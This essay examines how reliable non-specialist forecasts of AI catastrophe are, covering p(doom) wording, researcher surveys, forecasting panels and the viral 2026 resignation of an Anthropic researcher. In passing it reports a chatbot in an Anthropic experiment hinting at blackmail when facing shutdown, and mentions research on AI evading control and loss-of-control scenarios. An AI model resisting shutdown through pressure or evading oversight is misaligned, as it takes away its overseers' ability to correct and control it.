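# How reliable are non-specialist forecasts of AI catastrophe?

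## What counts as a non-specialist forecast, and what would make it reliable?

A forecast of AI catastrophe is a claim about how likely AI is to kill a large part of humanity or permanently take control from it. People who build AI make such forecasts, as do journalists, economists, streamers and poll respondents. The subject reached a mass audience in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team (alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), then publicly backed him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Many people who do not work on AI now repeat that number, dispute it or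 offer their own. Whether anyone can check their forecasts depends first on how they are worded.

### From a sentence to a checkable forecast

Most of the words in an everyday prediction such as "AI will probably wipe us out within ten years" are vague, so two people could both agree with it while expecting quite different things.

The event is the least precisely defined part of the forecast. "Wipe us out" could mean killing everyone, killing nearly everyone, or ending civilisation with a billion people still alive. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran in 2022, defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The five-year limit makes the definition of catastrophe much stricter. As Scott Alexander points out in *The extinction tournament*,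 Genghis Khan's armies and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of the world's population, but over decades, so it is unclear whether anything in recorded history would qualify.

Some writers prefer a wider term, "existential catastrophe", which is harder to define. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* covers four broad approaches to defining it, of which human extinction is only the first. The FRI researcher who posts as Jhrosenberg has described trying to write a forecasting question based on the philosopher Toby Ord's definition. The team struggled to find satisfying criteria for an "unrecoverable dystopia", and even more for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. These may be the right outcomes to worry about, but they are very hard to turn into a question that a judge could resolve.

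The definition of the event also has to cover its cause. If terrorists use a chatbot to design a virus, one person will call the result an AI catastrophe and another will call it bioterrorism. A forecaster who has not said whether such a case counts can claim to have been right either way.

"Within ten years" is the best part of the sentence, because how much forecasters disagree can depend heavily on the event and the date. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments and usually no special training in the subject at hand. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives the median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 as 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics.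 The organisers also asked about a broader set of harms over the next thousand years, including major falls in population and very low well-being, and the medians were 40% and 30%.

"Probably" might be 55% or 95%, and only a number settles it.

A forecast may also be conditional, meaning that it gives the chance of one thing if another happens. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives the example of how a Democratic election win would change the chance of a stock market crash. Someone may think that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) would very probably kill us, but that nobody will build it this century. Their conditional forecast is then high even though their plain forecast is low. Reassuring forecasts can also depend on unstated conditions. A reader replying to Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, observes that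 some optimists are surely assuming a ban or tight regulation. If so, it makes no sense to cite their optimism as a reason not to regulate.

The last element is resolution, which means settling the question by a stated procedure once the outcome is known. *Question writing and submission guidelines*, from the public forecasting website Metaculus, tells question writers to define their terms, name an authoritative source, rule on edge cases in advance and say what happens if the source stops publishing. The guidelines also borrow a test from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which a question passes if a genuine clairvoyant could look into the future and say definitely whether the event happened. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" fails because the clairvoyant would first have to ask how to tell such a goal from one the creators did supply. The guidelines suggest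 replacing such a question with several narrower ones that pass.

Rewritten along these lines, the dinner-table sentence becomes something like "There is a 60% chance that by 31 December 2036 fewer than 5,000 humans are alive, with AI systems acting against their operators' instructions as the main cause, whatever laws governments pass in the meantime." People don't talk like that, but this version is a forecast. It is still hard to check, and no change of wording can fix that. Tetlock's remedy for vague predictions was to fix an objective measure, set a deadline and wait, but Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, notes that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is that everyone will die.

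### Scenarios, warnings, fears and demands

Much of what people call a prediction of AI doom is a scenario, which explains how a catastrophe could happen but not how likely it is. In one such scenario, AI begins to improve AI faster than anyone can follow and ends up beyond its makers' control. Added detail tends to make a scenario more convincing while making it less probable, since every extra step also has to come true.

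In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who sees "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". As a warning to take the danger seriously, this could be sound advice whether the probability is 2% or 40%. But no future event would show it to be false, because it gives neither a probability nor a date.

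"I'm terrified of what's coming" describes a state of mind. A call to ban superintelligence, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's, is a policy demand. People with quite different estimates of the probability of catastrophe could support a ban, and others with those same estimates could oppose it because of its downsides. All of these positions may rest on a forecast, but a listener has to ask for it.

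Four public statements from 2025 and 2026 show how much the parts vary.

| Statement | Event | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, in Axios | Human extinction | Within the next decade | Over 10% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, in Axios | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% |
| Christiano, in Chivers | Irreversible loss of control | "Very near term" | "Meaningful" |
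| AI forecasting systems that FRI runs, in Harford | AI kills roughly a billion people | By 2050 | Under 5% |

Loosely worded forecasts also change as people repeat them. Amodei's 25% was the chance of things going "really, really badly". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites the same interview but gives the figure as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, which is a narrower and worse outcome with a time limit. FRI specializes in writing precise questions, so any source could make the same kind of change.

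### P(doom)

"P(doom)" is shorthand for a person's stated probability that AI leads to human extinction or a comparable disaster. The programmer Tim Tyler was using the term on the internet forum LessWrong by 2010, and it spread widely in 2023, after the release of GPT-4.

A p(doom) figure gives a probability without specifying what it is the probability of. *Stop talking about p(doom)*, an essay from the same forum, lists some of the claims it can stand for: that AI kills us within five to ten years, within 80 to 200 years, or soon after someone builds AI of a given level, whenever that is. A reader's comment on the essay gives an example. Alice announces a p(doom) of 90%, meaning that humans will probably lose control of their future. Bob expects the same future, but he takes "doom" to mean that everyone dies, so he answers 5%, and they both wrongly conclude that they disagree. *Taboo P(doom)*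 adds that the term can mean either the chance that disaster will happen or the chance that it is already inevitable. Someone who thinks the danger is large but avoidable would give very different answers to the two.

People also state high figures to show that they belong to a group, a reason unrelated to whether the figures are right.

Defenders of the term "P(doom)" reply that "I take the risk seriously" is even vaguer, and that asking for a number at least distinguishes someone who says 0.1% from someone who says 50%. That seems fair, and P(doom) is a tolerable way to open a conversation, but it is still too vague to put in a headline.

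### Who is a non-specialist?

A specialist works professionally in the field the forecast is about, and a non-specialist does not. Non-specialists therefore have little in common. They include a poll respondent who spends ten seconds on a question she has never considered and a forum member who has argued about it for a decade. They also include a video maker whose income depends on views, a newspaper commentator, and a physicist who is used to handling probabilities but has never trained a model. The streamer Destiny has given a p(doom) of 5%, and Lina Khan, former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, has given about 15%. Listing the two figures together does not show how either person arrived at theirs.

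Superforecasters are non-specialists too. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the XPT, calls them "generalists" and contrasts them with "specialists". They can still put a lot of work into their forecasts. In FRI's 2023 project, the median sceptic spent 80 hours, while the median member of the worried group, all of whom were domain experts, spent 31. Calling forecasters "non-specialists" doesn't settle whether that effort beats specialist knowledge, which is a question for evidence.

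"Specialist" is no easier to define. Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 people with research or professional experience in machine learning. All of them knew about machine learning algorithms, but 63% had at most heard the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem. The safety researchers in the sample knew somewhat less about technical machine learning than the other respondents did.

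Field also found that the people least familiar with safety concepts were the least worried. He attributes this to a gap in education, but it could equally be that people who already worry learn the vocabulary, and we can't tell which from a survey taken at one moment. Only about one in ten of the people he emailed replied, and safety researchers made up about 9% of respondents, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. It is easier to believe the more general claim that many capable engineers have never studied the arguments about catastrophe.

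"Non-specialist" is also hard to define because nobody is a specialist in the whole question. Forecasting Research Institute staff traced the disagreement in their 2023 project to four expectations: how soon AI will far surpass humans, how often AI systems will develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for an AI to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. The first two fall more or less within an AI researcher's field. The third involves logistics, weapons and biology, and the fourth belongs to political science, history and perhaps public administration. An AI researcher, a general or an epidemiologist who estimates the probability of extinction is therefore partly a non-specialist.

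### Accuracy, credibility and influence

Three properties of a forecast are easy to confuse. One is accuracy, which researchers measure by comparing a person's stated probabilities with how often the events occur. Accuracy describes a set of forecasts better than a single one, because one outcome provides very little evidence. Suppose one person puts the probability of extinction by 2036 at 10% and another puts it at 0.5%. If extinction has not happened by then, the first will have given that outcome 90% and the second 99.5%, so the evidence will favour the second by only about 1.1 to 1.

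Credibility is the strength of the reasons to trust a forecast before the outcome is known. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, which they republished in October 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that if they predicted an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would ask for evidence. They argue that a probability has no authority of its own, and that the figures for AI extinction do not come from any validated model or method. They object only to this use of numbers, and Narayanan advises one of FRI's expert panels. Their argument about credibility is strong, but it does not show whether a poorly grounded 10% is too high or too low.

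Influence is how many people believe a forecast or act on it, and it can vary independently of the other two. Harford recalls Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster who tried to apply Newton's ideas to the economy. His method did not work especially well, but he had success advertising the forecasts that had come true. Coxon's 110 million views are likewise a measure of influence, and they don't make his warning any more or less likely to be right.

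All of this applies equally to someone who says that nothing will happen. "It's just hype" has no event, date or probability, so it is no easier to check than "we're all doomed". Every year without a catastrophe seems to confirm it, but someone who put the risk at 1% a year would also expect almost every year to pass without one. Field's paper cites the AI researcher Yann LeCun for the view that the probability of catastrophe is effectively zero and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy for 99%. Both are very confident claims, and both need explaining. A forecast can be reassuring and checkable without claiming that nothing will happen. The experts cited in FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* put the probability of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050.

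### Base rates and reference classes

When a forecaster has no track record on a subject, one of the first things to check is whether they have counted similar past cases. Suppose a builder confidently promises to finish a kitchen by Christmas, but only six of his last twenty kitchens were ready on time. That 30% is the base rate, or how often events of this kind have happened, and the twenty kitchens are the reference class, the set of past cases chosen for comparison. A forecast that starts at 30% and shifts a little because this kitchen is small or the builder has hired help will usually be more accurate than one that starts from how convincing he sounded.

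The hard part is choosing which class of past jobs to compare with. Perhaps this kitchen is in a very old house, and the builder has worked on four such houses and finished every job late. Those jobs resemble the present one more closely than the builder's other work does, but four is a small sample. Someone who wants a particular answer can usually find a class that supports it.

Most of the argument about AI is over which reference class to use. The sceptics in FRI's 2023 project reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid end to humanity look very unlikely. The worried group reasoned that the arrival of a more intelligent species, humans, has often driven less intelligent ones to extinction, including large mammals on most continents. Both patterns are real, but they lead to very different starting probabilities. A forecaster who names the reference class and explains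 why AI belongs in it makes a claim that others can dispute.

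## How do predictions of AI catastrophe reach people outside the field?

People outside AI research get their probability of catastrophe from a post, a video, a talk or a politician, often after several others have passed it along. Hardly any of them work it out themselves. Jacob Coxon's resignation is a useful case because almost every step happened in public and within a week.

### From one researcher to the Senate

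Coxon, who was 27, worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. He had encountered the idea that AI might kill everyone long before he worked in the field. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he read the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* at school, and after university he became involved with London's "rationalists", a community that formed online and values rigorous reasoning. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and later moved to Anthropic.

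On 8 September 2026 he published seven posts on X, in which he wrote that people in the industry "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone before the decade is over. This is a claim about what they believe, and it includes an event and a deadline but no probability.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the probability of AI catastrophe at over 10% within a decade, in a reply that the computer scientist Newport quotes in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. The reply came within hours, since *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) had reported it by 07:33 UTC the next morning. Samuel Marks, also of Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

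A third researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) and the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) both present Benton as an Anthropic employee, but Hindustan Times reports that he had left in late August. He was well placed to know what Anthropic's staff think, but his support adds less than it first seems to, because he had been on the same British International Mathematical Olympiad team as Coxon and had just quit over similar worries.

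The posts had 115 million views on 9 September (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026), 150 million on the 10th (Fortune, 2026) and 169 million on the 13th (paddo). These figures come from a public counter and are consistent with each other, so there is little reason to doubt them. But X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, and one person can account for several. Huamani's (2026) report for the Associated Press, *‘Gambling with our lives’*, therefore makes too strong a claim when it says the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. paddo also lists 164,000 reposts, or about one for every thousand views.

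The billionaire Bill Ackman, the politician Andrew Yang and the political commentator Krystal Ball, none of them an AI researcher, were among those who passed the warning on. Some accounts also changed the timeframe of a forecast, which is an easy mistake to make. *Anthropic çalışanı Coxon'un istifası, geniş yankı uyandırdı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, turned Coxon's "by the end of the decade" into "within ten years", which adds about six years. The summary of paddo's post shortened Hubinger's forecast from "within the next decade" to "this decade". Newport does not believe that systems built on language models can become superintelligent and threaten humanity's existence on their own, but his piece ran under a headline about Anthropic threatening to kill billions, so anyone who read only the headline would have missed his doubt.

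Even an accurately quoted probability can take on a different meaning outside the field. Axios suggests that inside a laboratory, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Most people know such odds from aircraft and medicines, where 10% would be intolerable and would normally rest on a long record of tests. They may well be right to find 10% intolerable for AI too, but it would be a mistake to assume that the figure rests on a similar record.

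Politicians often repeated the warning without the number. Senator Bernie Sanders said that the people building AI "admit that it could threaten the future of humanity", and promised a bill to pause development and ban superintelligence. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Lichtenberg reports that in Britain a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence and a Labour MP proposed a ban on "out-of-control" model development. It is hard to say how much of this Coxon caused, as paddo notes that Sanders was already drafting his bill.

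Dario Amodei, Coxon's former chief executive, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than" he disagreed. The day before, Amodei had published an essay in favour of slowing AI development without halting it. Others offered reassurance. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said he admired Coxon's courage but condemned predictions of armageddon as irresponsible. President Trump said that a "strong and smart" president was the only guardrail the country needed. Neither Huang nor Trump gave a probability in the reported remarks.

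### Why earlier warnings spread less

Others had left leading laboratories with public warnings before Coxon. Jan Leike led OpenAI's alignment work until May 2024, when he resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, left in February 2026 and wrote in a letter that "the world is in peril".

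| Who | When | The warning | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike | May 2024 | OpenAI puts products before safety | About 6 million |
| Sharma | February 2026 | Several connected crises, AI among them | 1 million on the first day, later over 7 million |
| Coxon | September 2026 | AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Over 100 million overnight, 169 million after five days |

The first two counts need some care. Lichtenberg gives 6.1 million for Leike and roughly 1 million for Sharma in Fortune, which states that its journalists used generative AI as a research tool for the article. paddo gives nearly the same numbers but may have taken them from Fortune, which he cites elsewhere in his post, so the figure for Leike has only one clearly independent source.

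The figure of a million views for Sharma's post is misleading because it was taken early. Particle's *Anthropic Safeguards Research Lead Resigns With Public Warning* dates it to the afternoon of the day he posted, and The American Bazaar also describes a quick early count. The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises* puts the total at more than 7 million. On that count, Coxon's post still had about 24 times as many views as Sharma's, rather than 169 times.

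paddo calls the three resignations the "same warning" and credits the difference to the replies, because this time senior colleagues confirmed what the departing researcher had said. That probably helped. But the warnings were not the same. Leike criticised a company's priorities, and Sharma wrote that the peril came "not just from AI, or bioweapons". Only Coxon said that everyone might die, and soon. Nor was senior agreement new. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including founders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, had signed an open letter asking for tools to pace development, and it caused nothing like this reaction.

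The audience had also changed. The researcher Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, suggests that people were more receptive by September 2026 than they had been to earlier warnings, because they had read about AI agents hacking real companies and about breakthroughs in mathematics. Lichtenberg points to anger about data centres and electricity prices, and also to cascades, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep meeting it. These explanations all came after the event, and they fit this single case equally well. They agree that much of the difference in public response came from something other than the argument, which had hardly changed since 2023.

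### Was the spread organised?

Within a day, critics were calling the resignation a publicity campaign. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) pointed out that three prominent advocates on AI risk reposted Coxon within fifteen minutes, although his account had attracted almost no attention before. It added that in 2022 he had received a $20,000 scholarship from a foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder and major donor to AI safety work. The Wall Street Journal had also run an exclusive with him 18 minutes before his first post, timing that paddo attributes to an ordinary press embargo.

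Pirate Wires later reported that a communications firm with clients in AI safety had helped to arrange Coxon's media appearances. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* relays that report, which relies on two unnamed people and one email. If the report is right, it is hard to reconcile with Coxon's answer on Fox News, where he said "Not at all" when the host asked whether he had worked with third parties. Coxon told Hindustan Times that he decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and members of the AI safety community, who quickly amplified what he said. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2026) thinks the fear is heartfelt and the campaign was orchestrated, which can both be true.

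Coxon's incentives are mixed. He told Axios that he left Anthropic two months before any of his equity vested, which counts against the theory that he was trying to raise the company's value, but he still owns equity in OpenAI. In the same interview he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that he was worried about what the pressure to race would do later. So his posts are fairly good evidence of what researchers believe, weaker evidence of misconduct, and not really evidence about how superintelligence would behave.

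Both Townhall and Asianet Newsable concede that nothing in these stories refutes his warning. A publicist's work can explain why so many people saw a claim, but the claim may still be true. Organisation does matter when counting how many people share a view, because someone who hears the warning from ten accounts in one network has not heard ten independent opinions.

### Paid videos and fellowships

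Some of the attention is openly paid for. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes the Frame Fellowship in Berkeley, California, an eight-week programme for about a dozen experienced video makers, one of whom had made videos about romance novels. During the programme, they must devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. These include workplace automation as well as catastrophe, so not every video is about extinction.

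The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has funded 30 media projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, pays established creators because they reach far more people than its own YouTube channel does. The channel's videos drew just over 8,000 views in total across 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million, and an episode of the popular science programme SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million.

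Presentation can matter even more than money. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about a chatbot that hinted at blackmail when it faced shutdown in one of Anthropic's experiments. Few people watched it until Spartz changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. The video then reached 10 million views. Anyone who judged the danger by how often they saw the story would have become much more worried after the change, without learning anything new about AI.

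Spartz has since moved towards stories about how superhuman AI might take over, because stories evoke "the most primal caveman emotion". Such stories may hold an audience, but people also find detailed plots more convincing than they should.

Campaigners have a serious case for warning the public directly. If the danger is real and close, a plain warning that reaches millions is more valuable than a careful paper read by hundreds. Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, sees a "massive awareness gap" and says that people now get much of their information from creators. For a decade, donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars trying to persuade elite institutions, while the public heard little. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who founded a research nonprofit, argues that the field already has plenty of research on how AI can evade control and now needs people who can explain it.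 He found that technical vocabulary meant nothing to strangers, but "I think we might all die" started a conversation.

Sponsorship also doesn't determine what a presenter believes. Hank Green, who made the paid SciShow episode, says he leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us. He has interviewed both critics of AI hype and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing that superintelligence would cause human extinction.

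Critics object to these predictions on several grounds. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the human species. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit on AI and digital policy, says that money flowing into the opposing camps has polarised the field and drawn attention away from civil rights. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, the company's head of global affairs blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* makes a milder version of that complaint. It suggests that the movement raised the alarm before it had a broad coalition through which frightened people could act. Apart from the first, these objections concern the effects of spreading the predictions, not whether they are right.

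Some people inside the movement doubt that extinction is a good message. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and to children did best. They suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to a danger that nobody has experienced. Several of them work in campaign communications, so they have relevant experience but also an approach to promote. Ten months later, Coxon's post reached an enormous audience with the message they had advised against. This shows that extinction can hold people's attention, at least for a week, but the paper was about sustained political action, which takes much longer to judge.

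### Money on the reassuring side

Reassuring messages about AI also have wealthy backers. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Meta, OpenAI and technology figures close to President Trump back super PACs, American campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. These groups seek to minimise restrictions on the industry, and they portray AI safety advocates as "doomers" who hold back American progress and promote rules that would favour Anthropic. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, has started his own super PAC and blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI.

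The newspaper gives view counts and budgets for the alarming videos but none for the opposing side, so readers can't tell from its article which effort is larger. A video about extinction usually makes some claim about what will happen, while a political advertisement about jobs or competition with China can leave viewers less worried without making any forecast that could be checked.

AI companies have at times talked up the dangers of their own products, so commercial interest doesn't always favour reassurance either. Sceptics suspect the companies of doing this to make their products seem all-powerful. Hubinger's reply came weeks before a stock market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and Axios reports that some people took it for a terrible gaffe and others for calculated marketing. A reader therefore can't infer much from a speaker's financial interest.

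### What people see on TikTok and YouTube

*Memes > Doom*, a Free Systems analysis from before the Coxon episode, suggests that doom was a small part of what people heard about AI on video platforms, although viral cases make it look like the main part. The researchers collected about 25,000 TikTok and YouTube videos from 2026 by searching for keywords linked to positive or negative views of AI. They transcribed the videos automatically, had two language models sort them by attitude and topic, and checked the sorting against samples that people had audited. They then weighted each topic by views.

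Videos that embraced AI outnumbered videos that opposed it by about three to one. The largest group was jokes and visual effects, followed by advice on careers and productivity. Among the opposing videos, those about the theft of artists' work got 22% of views, deepfakes and misinformation 19%, lost jobs 13%, existential risk 8%, and data centres and energy 6%. The small share for data centres and energy is slightly at odds with the theory that anger about data centres prepared the ground for Coxon.

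If the three-to-one ratio also holds for views, existential risk accounted for about 2% of the views in the sample, or very roughly 40 million out of just over 2 billion. Coxon's single post passed that figure overnight. A view of a post counts for much less than a view of a video, so the two totals are not strictly comparable, but the difference is large enough to make the 8% figure a poor guide to what people were seeing by mid-September.

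Many of the most popular videos on existential risk were clips of the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton or summaries of what leading figures in the field think. An apparent non-specialist forecast is therefore often a specialist's forecast reported secondhand, and its reliability depends on both the original forecast and how accurately the video conveys it. The title of one popular video, "Godfather of AI: We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes!", gives a timeframe but doesn't specify an event.

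Keyword searches miss videos that use other words, and language models make mistakes when sorting them. A larger limitation is that view counts do not measure belief. One reader pointed out in a comment that the method would code a video with two million views as favourable to AI even if every commenter complained about "AI slop". Similarly, someone may watch a video about extinction because it is frightening or funny, without changing their opinion.

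### What an hour of argument does to an audience

To test whether hearing predictions of AI catastrophe changes minds, Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the same people before and after a book talk at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. The speaker, Nate Soares, co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about AI for many years. He spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and audience questions took another 13 minutes.

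About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that nobody outside the companies does much to impede them. The answers are therefore conditional forecasts of a broader event than extinction. Respondents chose one of seven ranges, and the median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80% (midpoints of 50% and 70%).

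The twenty-point jump in the median makes the talk look more persuasive than it was. The median moved that far because the ranges are wide and enough people near the middle moved up by one range. The average rose by only about six percentage points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of respondents did not change their answer. Of the 35 who changed, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

People who had heard only a little about the subject changed their estimates the most. Of these 15 people, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, and the average rise was 12 points. Among people who had heard a great deal, the average rise was 3 points. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates and the other eight kept theirs the same, but the group is too small to show a trend. The groups had started with similar estimates, so the differences between them appeared during the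 event.

Confidence also rose, and again it rose most among people who knew little beforehand, by 0.8 on a five-point scale compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Kestin and Soares read this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs and gained clarity. It could also mean that an hour with an articulate speaker makes a hard question feel easier than it is. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because, without knowing the right answer, nobody can tell whether the new estimates were better. The event had only one speaker, and an equally able sceptic might have moved the same newcomers just as far in the other direction.

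The sample was also unusual. People had chosen to spend an evening on a book with "everyone dies" in its title, and 93% of respondents already agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The matched results leave out half the audience. Some respondents may have felt they ought to give a higher number after the talk, even anonymously, and one of the two people reporting the results had given the talk. The paper acknowledges most of these problems. Its finding about newcomers is still plausible, since people with few existing views on a subject have less to weigh against a new argument. The second survey took place that same evening, so the results don't show whether the change lasted.

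## Where do the numbers that people repeat come from?

Most of the figures for AI catastrophe that reach non-specialists come from four kinds of source. Surveys of AI researchers can show how common a worry is in the field. A personal estimate by a well-known insider shows what one informed person believes. Written scenarios usually give a date rather than a probability, and can show at most that a route to disaster is coherent. In forecasting panels, a chosen group answers precisely worded questions, so their answers are the easiest to check later, as long as whoever reports them describes the question correctly.

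The figure of 10% has come out of surveys, insiders and panels alike, and it has meant something different nearly every time.

### "Half of AI researchers"

In March 2023 Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of the technology industry, gave a talk called *The A.I. Dilemma* that spread widely online. They said that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of humans going extinct because we can't control AI. They compared this to boarding a plane after half its engineers had given it a 10% chance of crashing.

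The statistic came from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In 2022 it asked how likely it is that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" will cause extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts invited people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 took part. Its methods *FAQ* gives a response rate of about 17%, which implies roughly 4,300 invitations. To keep the survey short, the organisers showed each question to a random subset of respondents, and 162 people answered this one. Their median answer was 10%, so the "half of AI researchers" were about 81 people.

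The small sample is the least of the problems, because 162 people chosen at random are enough to estimate what all 738 thought to within about eight percentage points. What Harris and Raskin left out matters more.

Those who repeated the figure dropped the word "disempowerment", which could describe a world where everyone is alive and machines make all the decisions. AI Impacts says it does not know how much of the probability respondents placed on literal extinction, and sees some evidence that the share is low. Those who repeated the figure also chose the question with the highest median, which specified loss of control. When AI Impacts asked about the same outcome from AI advances in general, the median was 5%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so a consistent person could not give it the higher probability. Different random groups answered the two questions,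 so no individual contradicted themselves, but the gap shows how tentative these estimates are. Finally, the respondents had published conference papers, but most had not built the AI systems in question.

The 2023 survey was much larger, with 2,778 respondents from six publication venues. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). So "half" was about right for one wording and roughly a third too high for another.

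Journalists made similar cuts. Gizmodo's headline, *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, omitted the disempowerment clause, making the survey sound more alarming. The article's first sentence made it sound less alarming by giving 5% as the chance that AI becomes uncontrollable and wipes out humanity. That 5% was the median for the general question, while the median for the loss-of-control question was 10%.

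AI Impacts published the fourth survey in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that the median answer to the general question had risen to 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three wordings, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered gave at least 10%. The 2023 slogan is therefore now a fair description of the people who answer this survey, as long as it includes the disempowerment that it originally left out.

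This round of the AI Impacts survey does not show what researchers think now, because they answered in December 2024, 21 months before publication and well before the incidents that alarmed so many people in the summer of 2026. Even the original source needs checking, because AI Impacts calls this round the largest survey of AI researchers "conducted at the time", but its previous round had over a thousand more respondents.

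### Why the average is three times the median

In 2023, 1,321 people answered the general question. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, so one journalist could report a figure about three times as high as another's from the same answers, by citing the mean instead of the median.

If ten researchers answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80%, the median, or middle of the list, is 5%. The mean is 16.3%, because the answers add up to 163 points, and the two highest answers contribute 120 of them. If the person who said 80% had said 20% instead, the mean would fall to 10.3%, but the median would still be 5%.

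The real answers are distributed in much the same way. Kauk (2026) reuses the survey's data in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* and reports that the middle 90% of answers range from 0% to 70%. With a median of 5%, answers can be at most five points below it but up to 95 points above, and there are enough high answers to pull the mean upwards.

Neither figure is the correct one. The median describes a typical respondent, while the mean is the average probability you would get by adopting the views of respondents picked at random. People can quote the median to sound calm or the mean to sound alarmed, so it helps to see the spread. It would be hard to call the fourth survey's results a consensus on 10%, since a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more, according to the chart Hanania reproduces.

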